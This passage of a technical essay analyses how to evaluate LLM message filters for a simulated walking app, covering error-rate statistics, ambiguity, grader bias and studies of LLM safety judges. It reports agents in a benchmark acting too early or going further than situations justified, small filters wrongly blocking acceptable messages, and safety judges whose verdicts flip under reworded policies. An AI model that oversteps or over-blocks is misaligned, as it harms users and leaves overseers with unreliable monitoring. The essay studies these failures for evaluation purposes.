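| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.9% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.3% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1.6% |

A small uncertainty in the rate of wrong blocks matters when cannot-walk days are rare. If Llama 3 70B's true rate were 0.6%, it would make about 6 wrong blocks for every 53 right ones in the 5.3% setting. About 90% of its blocks would then be right, rather than the 100% calculated from the raw count.

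The limits also show that the July test can't rank the three models on wrong allows, in which an injured person gets a walking suggestion. One, two and three errors in 500 are all compatible with the same underlying rate. An evaluator would need about 3,900 cannot-walk descriptions per model to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.6%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 descriptions with no errors. The simulated trials are far too small for either purpose. A filter that correctly classified all dozen or so cannot-walk descriptions in the rarest setting could still have an error rate of 22%.

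Comparing models on a common type of error takes fewer descriptions than comparing them on a rare one. The 95% interval for the rate of wrong blocks is about 20% to 27% for Llama 3 8B and about 13% to 20% for Gemma 2. Because both models were tested on the same texts, only the texts that exactly one model got wrong help to rank them. If the models had no errors in common, Llama 3 8B would have 116 of these texts and Gemma 2 would have 80, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Any overlap in their errors would make chance an even less likely explanation. By this calculation, Gemma 2 blocks fewer acceptable messages.

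All of this assumes that the descriptions are independent, meaning that the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. That is doubtful here because ChatGPT wrote them all, using one prompt for each state, and many of the printed examples are close to paraphrases. The can-walk list, for example, includes "I'm in a great mood", "I'm in high spirits" and "I'm in a positive state of mind". A filter that misreads one of these will probably misread the others, so together they provide little more evidence than a single text.

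Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the texts fall into groups of $m$ paraphrases, and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group agree, then $n$ texts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. When $\rho$ is 0, paraphrases are as good as unrelated texts, and when it is 1, the filter gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose that a list of 500 consists of 50 ideas with ten wordings each, and that $\rho$ is 0.5. The list is then worth about 91 independent texts. The upper limit for zero errors rises from 0.6% to 3.3%, and even the difference between Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B on wrong blocks could be luck. The real values of $m$ and $\rho$ are unknown, but an evaluator can estimate the effect by sorting the texts into groups by meaning before running the filter. Resampling whole groups rather than single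 texts then gives an honest interval.

Running the same text through the model ten times doesn't help either. It measures how much the verdict varies between calls, which is useful but a separate question. Generating more text with the same prompt is also limited, because ChatGPT may never write some of the things that real people do. It would be better to combine descriptions from several generators with descriptions from actual participants, and to report errors separately for each source.

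### When only the shares are known

Outside a simulator, evaluators often know only the rate at which a model recommends action. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and describe each one, including their mood, health and surroundings. Eight versions of GPT-4o, which differed in their prompts and training, then decided whether to send an activity message at each moment. They chose to send one in 2,345 of 3,600 decisions (65%). The data don't establish when a message would have been right, so we can't tell whether 65% is too high or too low. Participants also rated only the messages that a model chose to send, so their ratings can't be used to identify messages that were wrongly blocked.

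A stated rule for the right decision allows a better comparison. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, used records of 800 Open University students to test how well AI systems advise on who needs help. At four points in the course, each system chose between a tutor call, study material, a reminder, a lighter workload and no action. The ground truth came from a hindsight rule based on scores, online activity, lateness and the final result, which none of the systems could see. Atkinson discloses a conflict of interest as founder and chief executive of Verificate, which develops the trained decision system compared with the language models in this test.

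On day 56, the rule required action for 29.9% of students. GPT-4o, given a summary of each student's record, recommended action for 73.5%. Atkinson calls the gap a "43 percentage-point false-positive intervention rate", but it is the difference between two shares of all students. A false-positive rate is the share of students needing no action for whom the model recommended it anyway.

The true false-positive rate must be higher. Of 1,000 students, 299 needed action and 701 didn't, and GPT-4o recommended action for 735. Even if those 735 included all 299 who needed it, the other 436 did not. That is 62% of the 701, or 61% if the share recommended for action is rounded to 73%. If GPT-4o missed any student who needed action, the rate was higher still.

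GPT-4o's accuracy limits how many unneeded recommendations it could have made. Atkinson reports in the text that GPT-4o matched the rule for 51.9% of students on day 56, or 519 in 1,000. At most 299 of those students needed action, so it correctly left at least 220 alone. It therefore recommended action for at most 481 of the 701 students who didn't need it, or 69%. The main results table gives an accuracy of 89.8% for the same test, which can't be right. With at least 436 unneeded recommendations per 1,000 students, accuracy can't exceed 56.4%.

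Two tables also disagree on the share of students who needed action. One gives 10.3% for day 14 and 29.9% for day 56, while the other gives 93% and 23.8%. For day 56, 29.9% is more believable because it fits the lower accuracy, whereas a share of 23.8% would have limited accuracy to 50.3%. Even so, the study needs an independent recalculation before anyone relies on its finer comparisons.

A difference of shares can also hide errors completely. If a filter wrongly blocks 100 messages and wrongly allows 100 others, it blocks exactly as many as it should. Errors probably offset each other in much the same way on day 28 in a version where GPT-4o could search the student database. The share of students it recommended action for was only 3.4 percentage points higher than the rule required, yet it disagreed with the rule on 42% of students. Some of those disagreements were over which action to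 take, such as a reminder instead of a tutor call, which the difference of shares doesn't measure.

Like any hindsight rule, the student rule uses the final result, so some of what it counts as error depends on information that nobody had at the time. Atkinson chose its thresholds, and GPT-4o wasn't told them. Atkinson's trained system and a standard statistical classifier, which both learned from examples labelled by the rule, matched it for at least 88% of students at every point. As Atkinson acknowledges, this mostly shows that the rule is easy to learn from examples. A fairer comparison for the language models is doing nothing for any student, which matched the rule for 70.1% of students on day 56. Two GPT-4o versions that looked up student records did worse, at 67.2% and 59.1%.

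### A grader that missed the problem

Many developers would have another language model grade such a system's answers. Atkinson did this with DeepEval, a widely used grading tool, scoring whether each recommended action was appropriate and whether the reasoning was useful. The GPT-4o version with database access scored 0.818, and the version with ordinary document search scored 0.743. But the document-search version matched the rule more often, on 65% of students compared with 56%, averaged over the four dates.

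Two other versions used the same trained system to make every decision and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation. Their decisions were identical, but the grader gave one 0.849 and the other 0.918. The wording alone accounted for a gap almost as large as the one between the two GPT-4o versions.

These results come from one grading tool on one task, and the grades vary between parts of the paper. But message filters could plausibly have the same problem, since the filter's reason for messaging the person with anxiety also sounded sensible. Comparing the verdict with the hidden state avoids the problem because the filter's explanation doesn't affect the score.

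Atkinson also tried to correct the over-intervention with a new prompt. Atkinson told GPT-4o that most students don't need help, set out criteria for each action, included at least two examples where the right answer was to do nothing, and lowered the setting that controls the randomness of the output. The bias then reversed. On day 56, the original document-search version recommended action for a share of students 28 points above what the rule required, and the new version for a share about 6 points below.

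The earlier arithmetic also gives a minimum for the share of struggling students the system missed. In the table for this experiment, the rule called for action for 23.8% of students, and the system with the new prompt flagged 18.1%, so it missed at least 24% of the students who needed help. If the rule's true share was 29.9%, it missed at least 39%. If missing a struggling student is much worse than making an unnecessary phone call, the new prompt could have made the system worse overall.

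The results don't fully support Atkinson's conclusion that only training on labelled examples, not prompting, can calibrate a language model reliably. Accuracy on day 56 rose from 67.2% to 87.8% with the new prompt. On day 28, the prompted model was 1.6 points below the rule's rate, while Atkinson's trained system was 8.7 points above it. The comparison isn't quite fair to the trained system, since Atkinson wrote the prompt after seeing the first results and tested the two systems on different groups of students. The experiment does show that an evaluator has to recount both kinds of error after every change to the prompt.

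### Newer agents also act too readily

GPT-4o had the opposite bias to the two smaller message filters, which blocked far too much. The student adviser had to suggest something useful, while the filters had to check for risks to the user under a prompt that prohibited messages to anyone sick or injured. A model's bias in one role is therefore a poor guide to its bias in another.

GPT-4o is also an old model, but the tendency to act too readily has persisted in newer ones. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, tested ten recent models as assistants that offer help without being asked. Each model saw a sequence of events in a fictional person's email, calendar and other apps, could look up further records, and then chose to do nothing, alert the person, prepare something or carry out an action. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses across 400 scenarios. They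 accepted 72.9% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.8% of those from the second best, Claude Opus 5.5.

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, of which 2,188 (61.2%) came too early or went further than the situation justified. Those 2,188 were 27% of all responses. Neither percentage is the rate at which models act when they should hold back. Calculating that rate would require a count of the moments when holding back was right.

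A model can have a low rate of wrongly doing nothing because it rarely does nothing at all. In the benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B never made this error in 800 responses, but it chose to do nothing in only three of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the error in 7.4% of its responses, the second-highest rate of the ten models. However, it did nothing 30% of the time, and the annotators approved of about three-quarters of those decisions. Ranking the models by this error alone would put Gemini 3.8 Flash near the bottom, although it is one of the most careful.

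Pei and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing models at the same moments, with the same annotator judging both. Across 623 shared moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Acceptable interventions rose by 5.9 points, but acceptable decisions to do nothing fell by 20.7, a net loss of 14.8 points. More intervention isn't always worse, though, since Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B at their 201 shared moments and its acceptance rate was 14.4 points higher. The same method would work well for message filters, since a simulator can show two filters the same descriptions on the same days.

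The benchmark has no hidden state, so its ground truth is one annotator's judgement of each response. Its 8,000 responses are far from independent, because they come from 400 scenarios in 50 fictional lives, all written by one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The designers chose how often intervening would be premature, and sampled early and late moments about equally. With more late moments, there would probably be fewer premature interventions, even if the models behaved the same way. So Pei and colleagues caution that their results aren't an estimate of how often these failures happen in everyday use.

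## Separating unclear descriptions from faulty judgement

The model messaged the simulated person who wrote "I am dealing with anxiety" because it judged that a tailored message could help. The simulator counted this as a wrong allow. That result doesn't show why the model made the mistake, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

The model may have misread the description. Karine and Marlin also quote its reasons for two correct blocks, one for a sore leg and one for dizziness. In both cases, the model concluded that the user could not walk. Its reason about anxiety doesn't mention walking, so it may have responded to the person's mood without considering whether they could go out. A better model or a clearer prompt might fix that.

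But sending the message could also have been a reasonable guess. Many people with anxiety can walk, and some go for a walk to ease it. If most people who write this sentence can walk, a careful reader would send the message and would sometimes be wrong. To avoid those errors, the app would need more information, such as the person's answer to a follow-up question, rather than a better model.

The label may also be wrong. Severe anxiety can keep someone indoors, but the simulator treats everyone who writes the sentence as unable to walk. If that is unrealistic, the evaluator should correct the list, not the filter.

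### What the 6% figure covers

Karine and Marlin attribute the wrong decisions to ambiguous descriptions. They add, as reassurance, that such descriptions come up on fewer than 6% of days, and that when the filter wrongly allows a message, the app behaves as it would have without a filter.

The 6% figure measures how often descriptions are ambiguous, not how often the model misjudges them. It is a share of all days, but in the January version only cannot-walk days have text. If cannot-walk days make up 25% of all days, almost a quarter of them could have ambiguous descriptions. If they make up 9.1%, 66% could. At 5.3%, the claim would hold even if every description were ambiguous. Karine and Marlin don't say which setting the figure comes from.

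The January list has 20 sentences, so in the 25% setting each one is the active description on about 1.25% of days. A figure below 6% is therefore consistent with four of the sentences being ambiguous. Besides the one about anxiety, "I am tired", "I need to rest" and "I feel unwell" may also be ambiguous. A filter that sent a message after any of these four would miss a fifth of the days when the person can't walk.

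Karine and Marlin identified the ambiguous sentences by looking at the wrong decisions and finding that the text was unclear. They don't report how often the model handled unclear text correctly, or a definition of "unclear" chosen before they saw the errors. Almost any short sentence can look ambiguous once a model has misread it, so this explanation needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

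The May paper repeats the 6% figure, which is hard to reconcile with its own accuracy score for Llama 3 8B. Karine and Marlin report that this model was right on 87 of 100 descriptions on average. If ambiguity caused all 13 errors, at least 13 of the 100 descriptions were ambiguous. In the 25% setting, those 13 would be active on at least 6.5% of days, and on 19.5% if they all came from the can-walk list. So either some errors came from clear descriptions, or ambiguous descriptions were more common in that setting than the paper states. Llama 3 70B made only two errors, which is compatible with the 6% figure.

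The second reassurance applies only to wrong allows. A wrong block, which was the usual error of the two smaller models in July, prevents the person from receiving a suitable message.

The anxiety example and the 6% figure don't appear in the July paper, and ambiguity is a poor explanation for the errors there. Llama 3 8B wrongly blocked 23.2% of the fine messages, going by the counts rebuilt from its scores. If that happened because 23.2% of the can-walk descriptions were so unclear that a human reader could only toss a coin, the chance of sorting 50 random ones without a mistake would be about 0.2%, yet Karine and Marlin did so in their hand check. Given the same descriptions and prompt, Llama 3 70B wrongly blocked none of the fine messages. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to give the right answer, and the smaller models didn't use it properly.

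### Unavoidable and excess error

Research on language models has a standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as coming from the data, for example from ambiguous inputs, so that no change to the model can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. A simulator makes it possible to measure a similar split in a filter's errors.

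The unavoidable error is the error rate of the best possible reader, who knows how often people in each state write each text. For every text, this reader assumes the state that more often goes with it, and is wrong whenever the other state is true. Adding up those cases over all texts $x$ gives

$$E_{\min} = \sum_x \min\{P(x, \text{can walk}),\; P(x, \text{cannot walk})\}$$

where $P(x, \text{can walk})$ is the share of all decisions in which the person can walk and the description is $x$. If the filter's overall error rate is $E$, its excess error is $E - E_{\min}$.

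Suppose that "I slept badly" makes up 4% of the descriptions from people who can't walk and 2% of those from people who can. Over 1,000 days in the 25% setting, it is the active description on 10 of the 250 cannot-walk days and 15 of the 750 walking days, so someone who writes it has a 40% chance of being unable to walk. The best reader sends the message and makes 10 unavoidable errors. A filter that blocks the message is wrong on 15 days, five more than necessary.

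The right verdict on the same sentence depends on the population. The table shows the calculation for all four settings, again for 1,000 days and assuming that the policy proposes a message every day.

| Share of cannot-walk days | Sentence active, cannot walk | Sentence active, can walk | Chance that the writer can't walk | Better verdict | Unavoidable errors | Excess errors from the other verdict |
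|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 15 | 12.5 | 55% | Block | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 10 | 15 | 40% | Send | 10 | 5 |
| 9.1% | 3.6 | 18.2 | 17% | Send | 3.6 | 14.5 |
| 5.3% | 2.1 | 18.9 | 10% | Send | 2.1 | 16.8 |

The better verdict changes when the share of cannot-walk days passes one third. Without the base rate, a filter has no way to determine which verdict is better, and if it gives the same verdict in every population, it makes avoidable errors in some of them. In a mostly healthy population, blocking after this sentence produces about 19 errors per 1,000 days, nearly 17 more than the better verdict would.

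For a single text, the excess error equals the gap between the two joint probabilities, multiplied by how often the filter picks the worse verdict. If the filter in the 25% setting sends the message 70% of the time and blocks it 30%, it averages 11.5 errors, 1.5 of them excess. Texts whose two joint probabilities are nearly equal add very little excess error whatever the filter does. An evaluator looking for faulty judgement will therefore learn more from descriptions that clearly favour one state.

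Subtracting the unavoidable error can change how two filters compare. When both simulator states draw 40% of their descriptions from a common list, the best reader is wrong on 10% of days in the 25% setting. Filters with error rates of 12% and 14% therefore have excess errors of 2 and 4 percentage points, so the second has twice the excess error of the first. A filter whose error rate stayed below 10% over many trials would have to be using information from outside the description.

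These definitions treat wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking as equally bad. If one is worse, the evaluator can multiply each probability by the severity of the corresponding error before taking the minimum.

The calculation also needs the true frequencies of the texts, and a sample of descriptions can give very misleading estimates of them. If every description in a sample is unique, each one appears with only one state. The smaller of the two observed probabilities is then zero, so the estimated unavoidable error is also zero and all errors are attributed to the filter, as with the sentence about anxiety in the original simulator. The evaluator has to set the frequencies deliberately, or group similar descriptions and estimate a frequency for each group.

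A panel of readers can supply an estimate. Suppose the readers are told that 25% of people can't walk on a given day, and they judge that 80% of those who write "I am dealing with anxiety" could manage a walk. The simulator matches this judgement if the sentence makes up, say, 3% of the descriptions for people who can't walk and 4% for people who can. Sending the message is then the better verdict, and an occasional wrong allow counts as unavoidable. This would settle the dispute over the label without assuming that everyone with anxiety can walk.

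### Checks that narrow down the cause

Excess error shows that a filter is doing worse than it could, but not where it goes wrong. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety decision into two steps, working out what the text means and then applying a policy to that meaning. These steps also fit the message filter, which can misread the description, or read it correctly and misapply the rule.

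Each check below changes or isolates one part of the decision. Karine and Marlin do not report running these checks on the anxiety case in any of their three papers.

1. State the hidden fact. The evaluator adds "The user cannot walk today" to the prompt and leaves the rest as it was. If the filter now blocks the message, it can apply the rule, and the difficulty was in getting from the description to the fact. If it still sends the message, a clearer description wouldn't have helped. For a wrong block, the added sentence is "The user can walk today".
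2. Ask only for the probability that the person can walk. This prompt contains the description and the base rate but no app, message or rule. For "I slept badly" in the 25% setting, the right answer is 60%. A model that answers 95% has misjudged the text. A model that answers 60% and then blocks has judged it well, and the problem lies in how it turns that estimate into a verdict.
3. Run the original prompt again, perhaps 20 times. A verdict that comes up wrong every time has a stable cause. One that comes up wrong half the time is near a tipping point, and its appearance in a single run was partly luck.
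4. Reword the rule without changing its meaning. If the verdict changes more often than it does between identical runs, the wording of the rule is affecting the decision.
5. Show the description to people who don't know the hidden state, and ask each of them for the same probability as in the second check. If they put the chance of walking near 50%, the text is unclear. If they confidently and correctly name the state that the filter got wrong, the filter is at fault. If they are confident and the simulator disagrees, the evaluator should look at the label.

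In the anxiety case, suppose the model blocks the message when the prompt states that the person can't walk, but estimates an 80% chance that they can walk when the prompt leaves this out. Then the model can apply the rule, and it sent the message because it thought the person could probably walk. That was a reasonable guess if the panel also says 80%, but a misreading of the sentence if the panel says 20%.

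July's wrong blocks could also come from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring rule. The prompt explains that each message raises habituation, and it asks about long-term consequences, so a model might block a message to a healthy person to keep them from tiring of the app. The ground truth depends only on whether the person can walk, so such a block would count as an error of judgement about walking. If the filter keeps blocking after the prompt states that the person can walk, as in the first check, the evaluator should suspect this mismatch.

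Panel members should give probabilities rather than votes because a vote can hide ambiguity. If 20 people all think the writer of "I slept badly" has a 60% chance of being able to walk, all 20 will vote "can walk" and the description will look unambiguous. A split vote is also imprecise with a panel of this size. If 12 of 20 readers choose "can walk", the share in a larger group of similar readers could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. A large panel is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for the errors that the other checks don't explain and a random sample of other descriptions.

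The evaluator should also run the automated checks on some correct decisions. If the filter has an even chance of judging each of 100 descriptions correctly, one run will produce about 50 errors. About 25 of those will be correct on a retry with a new prompt, even if that prompt is no better. Rerunning the original prompt on the same 50 descriptions shows how much improvement to expect from chance alone.

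Unstable verdicts are a poor substitute for a panel, because a model's verdicts can vary when it lacks knowledge as well as when the text is unclear. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that common measures of a model's uncertainty mix these two causes, which makes them less reliable for predicting errors when questions are ambiguous. A model can also confidently give the same answer every time, even when the sentence is ambiguous.

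*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends estimating ambiguity from the plausible meanings of an input rather than from variation in a model's answers, which also reflects what the model knows. An evaluator could adapt this by listing situations that might lead someone to write "I am dealing with anxiety". The person might be nervous before an exam or having a panic attack that makes it hard to leave the house, and these have different implications for a walk. Such a list can show that the sentence has several readings, but data on how common each one is must still come from people or records.

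### How much the wording of a rule matters

Weng, Feng and Xie (*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, 2026) carried out the rewording check on a large scale. They tested language models as safety judges, which read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Like the message filter, the judges had to apply a written rule to a text, although they weren't deciding whether to block an action in advance.

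The test used 500 records from two public benchmarks. For each record, another language model rewrote the policy in five ways. Three of the rewrites kept the meaning and changed only the sentence structure, the vocabulary or the position of exceptions. Three human annotators compared these rewrites with the original on six points, including the strength of each prohibition, the exceptions, and the default in doubtful cases. The test included one of these rewrites only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved all six points. The other two rewrites deliberately changed the meaning slightly, for example from "must not" to "should avoid".

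Weng and colleagues also ran each original prompt three times. They set the models' temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, yet between 0.7% and 6.8% of paired runs disagreed, depending on the model. They subtracted this baseline from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite to get the excess flip rate, which excludes changes expected from ordinary variation between runs.

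| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Excess flips, all meaning-preserving rewrites | Excess flips when exceptions move | Share of all flips that occur on clear cases after meaning-preserving rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 29% |
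| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 31% |

The first four are small, cheap models of the kind that companies use for automated checks. Weng and colleagues added GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of its family, to see whether a stronger model would do better. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, and almost as many in the baseline, where the prompt stayed the same, so those figures don't show a strong reaction to wording.

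In the headline result, rewrites with the same meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. That figure is for DeepSeek-V3.2 when the exceptions moved to the front of the policy. The full results include a higher figure, 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. Gemini's figures are less certain because many of its answers were malformed, and the 10.4% excludes them.

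The last column of the table gives the share of each judge's flips, not of its verdicts, that occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that preserved the meaning. Weng and colleagues call these flips unreasonable. Across the four small judges, the share ranges from 18% to 43%, or from 15% to 34% if rewrites that move exceptions are left out. These figures include flips that would have happened without the rewrite. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, yet its share was 31%, so its clear-case flips are probably ordinary variation between runs.

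The sample's make-up also affects this share. In the samples for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two-thirds of the records with ambiguity labels were clear, and three of the five rewrites preserved the meaning. If flips were spread evenly across all records and rewrites, 40% of them would count as unreasonable. DeepSeek's 43% is close to that, which suggests its flips had little to do with whether the case was ambiguous.

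The excess flip rate was 2.7% on clear records and 3.8% on ambiguous records for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% and 4.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An evaluator who took a changed verdict as a sign of unclear text would therefore often be wrong.

However, one of the study's benchmarks has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and the study calls a record "ambiguous" if the labels differ. People may agree on what happened in such a record but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. "I am tired", by contrast, is ambiguous because a fact is missing. The study is good evidence that wording can change verdicts on clear cases, but it doesn't measure how judges behave when the facts are unclear.

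A judge that ignored the policy would also pass a rewording test. Weng and colleagues controlled for this by switching from a strict policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of the changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected. The judges were responding to the policy, but perhaps too much. Even on records with the same human label under both standards, the four small judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. The human labellers worked from different instructions, so this isn't an exact error count, but it suggests that an evaluator should check how many verdicts change as well as the direction.

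Results for one policy may not carry over to another. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips of the small judges to the most, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 0.5%. The message filter therefore needs its own test with the prompt the app will use. Weng and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of about 185 descriptions to detect an excess flip rate of 5% above a 5% baseline, and 477 to detect one of 3%. The July lists are long enough for either.

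Someone also has to check that each new wording preserves the rule. The May prompt prohibits messages "if the user is sick, injured or cannot walk". Moving that condition to the end of the sentence doesn't change the rule. But changing it to "if the user is too sick or injured to walk" would allow a message to someone with a cold who can still walk, so a different verdict after that rewrite could be correct.

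### Whether the filter uses what the prompt tells it

The first check assumes that a model will use a fact stated in the prompt. Alloula and colleagues tested this assumption on ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three specialised safety models. Each model classified users' requests as safe or unsafe, and some prompts included an explanation of an unfamiliar term.

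On 194 English prompts that depended on slang or events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. They didn't help consistently on a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, where more than 70% of the verdicts stayed the same. Most of the judges could probably interpret the regional terms without help, and a correct verdict shouldn't change, so the unchanged verdicts aren't necessarily a failure. Irrelevant explanations did little harm to accuracy on either set.

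Judges changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained rare words. This is consistent with judges relying on added information mainly when they have no strong default verdict. "I am dealing with anxiety" contains only common words, so a model may already have a strong default response to it. If the filter still sends the message after the prompt states that the person can't walk, that default could be the reason.

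The judges had much more trouble with changes to the rule. Alloula and colleagues gave them two altered definitions of "unsafe". One classed all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe, while the other classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even in neutral information. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Removing the definition made almost no difference to accuracy under the original policy. The judges seem to have relied largely on a standard they had learned in training, which usually agreed with the written one.

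This seems to conflict with the large changes that Weng and colleagues saw when they switched from a strict to a lenient policy. The results may differ because a policy that tells the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases fits easily with a model's training, while one that declares self-harm content safe contradicts it. The studies also used different models and measured different things, since Alloula and colleagues compared the number of changes with the number that should have occurred.

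A simple test of the message filter is to delete the instruction about sick and injured users and run the same descriptions again. If the verdicts hardly change, the model is probably using its default judgement about when to encourage exercise. That might work well for a twisted ankle, where the default and the rule agree, but it would be a problem for researchers who wanted to message people with mild anxiety but not people with a cold, because editing the rule might have little effect.

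Alloula and colleagues also had the judges sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2", with the same definitions as before but no mention of safety in the prompt. When the definitions were altered, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often as in the ordinary version, though still less often than they should have. Much of the difficulty therefore came from what the models associate with safety, not from an inability to understand the definitions.

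That result gives some support to asking a filter for its verdict and, separately, for the probability that someone can walk. A question about whether someone can walk is less likely to trigger a model's habits of being helpful or cautious. The support is indirect because Alloula and colleagues changed the names of the categories and didn't ask for probabilities. Their 13 judges date from 2024 to March 2026, and newer models may follow unusual rules more closely.

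### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A model can produce a sensible reason for either verdict, so asking it why it made a decision would be much quicker but unreliable. The May prompt even requires the model to give a reason for each verdict before deciding, so it already has an argument for whichever one it chooses.

Weng and colleagues give an example in which rewording the policy changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdict, although the policy's meaning and the agent's actions stayed the same. The agent had found public-health material online and republished it in a blog post, and both human labels were "safe". With the original policy, DeepSeek's verdict was also "safe" in all three runs. The verdict was the same after a change to the policy's sentence structure, with the explanation that the agent had "operated within legal and ethical boundaries". When synonyms replaced some of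 the policy's words, the verdict became "unsafe", on the grounds that the agent had posted copyrighted content without checking for permission.

Each explanation sounds plausible alone. The material was under copyright in both versions, so copyright can't account for the change, but a reviewer who saw only the second explanation might conclude that copyright had decided the case. The reviewer would need the paired runs to see that the wording made the difference.

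An explanation can still help the evaluator choose what to test. The model's reason for messaging the person with anxiety leaves out walking, which makes a misreading more plausible. The evaluator can test this by asking the model for the probability that the person can walk, or by adding an instruction to consider walking first. If the model then reliably blocks the message, and does so more often than in reruns of the original prompt, the omission probably mattered. If it rates the person as very likely able to walk but still sends the message, the omission was probably incidental, and the evaluator can compare the model's estimate with the panel's.

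## Tracing errors through to the person's outcome

Suppose the filter misreads two users' descriptions. One user has a twisted ankle, and the app still suggests a walk. The other feels fine, but the filter blocks their message. An accuracy score counts each as one error, but the consequences differ. The first user would have received the same message without the filter, while the second misses a message only because of it.

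Karine and Marlin rely on this fallback to the policy's own choice to argue that the filtered app still outperforms the unfiltered one. Whether their conclusion follows depends on the version of the simulator.

### Whether a filter can leave people worse off

In the January version, every block is right. A right block loses no steps and lets habituation fall instead of rise, so if the policy made the same proposals with and without the filter, the filtered trial could never end with fewer steps. This argument is close to a proof, but the policy's proposals change once its records differ, so an unlucky filtered trial could still end with fewer steps.

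The argument fails for the May and July versions because they also permit wrong blocks. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out the same weakness in filters for learned policies generally, since an inaccurate filter can discard the best action even when that action is safe. In the messaging simulator, a wrong block reduces the person's step count that day by up to 190. The person also misses the drop in disengagement risk that a suitable message brings, which can make a later wrong allow more harmful.

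Suppose a person's risk is 0.6, and messaging them when they can't walk adds a penalty of 0.4. A matching message on a day when they can walk lowers the risk to 0.54. If the filter wrongly allows a message the next day, when they can't walk, the risk rises to 0.94. But if the filter had blocked the first message, the risk would have stayed at 0.6, and the same error the next day would have raised it to 1, making the person quit. An app with no filter would have sent both messages and kept this person in the study.

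The fallback argument also depends on a person reacting to an ill-suited message the same way whether or not the app asked how they were. This is true in the simulator, where the penalty is the same in both cases. But an app without a filter has no reason to ask. By Karine and Marlin's reasoning about trust, a real person who has just typed "I twisted my ankle" may well resent such a message more than someone whose app never asked.

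### What the trials found

In January, Karine and Marlin ran ten trials with the filter and ten without it in the 25% setting. The median total reward, which is roughly the number of extra steps over 50 days, was 919.9 with the filter and 622.5 without it. The middle half of the trials ranged from 852.6 to 990.4 with the filter and from 600.4 to 699.4 without it. The filter also did better in most of the other settings.

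This 48% advantage must have come from lower habituation, along with any differences in what the policy learned. Keeping people in the study didn't contribute, because no one could quit in the January version.

In July, Karine and Marlin ran five trials for each of the four walking settings under both a mild penalty of 0.05 and a harsh one of 0.4, and published the totals as charts. The filtered app did clearly better in the two settings where people often become unable to walk, and its lead grew with the harsher penalty. The results were much closer under either penalty in the two settings where people can almost always walk.

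They looked more closely at the 25% setting, using Llama 3 8B as the filter. With the mild penalty, every trial lasted the full 50 days with or without the filter, but habituation was much higher without it. With the harsh penalty, no unfiltered trial reached day 50. So the filter can raise total steps by keeping people responsive or by keeping them enrolled, and the total alone doesn't show which effect is responsible.

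Two of the July results look odd at first. The filtered app collected more steps in the settings where people were more often unable to walk, although people take no steps on days when they can't walk. Also, trials with Llama 3 70B, which had made one error on 1,000 descriptions, collected fewer steps than trials with the less accurate models.

### Why extra silence raises the step count

Karine and Marlin attribute the first result to habituation and suggest that it may also explain the second. Thompson sampling optimizes only for today's steps, and sending a message never yields fewer steps that day than sending none, so the policy sends more messages than would maximize total steps. Blocking a message gives the person a rest that the policy would not have given, and later messages then have more effect.

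The simulator's equations show how large this effect can be. If a person can walk every day, starts with no habituation, and would get a matching message every day, then every block is wrong. For this person, the table gives the total under several fixed blocking patterns.

| Pattern | Wrong blocks in 50 days | Decision accuracy | Extra steps in 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 100% | 1,900 |
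| Block every fourth message | 12 | 76% | 2,614 |
| Block every second message | 25 | 50% | 3,335 |
| Block two of every three messages | 33 | 34% | 2,723 |

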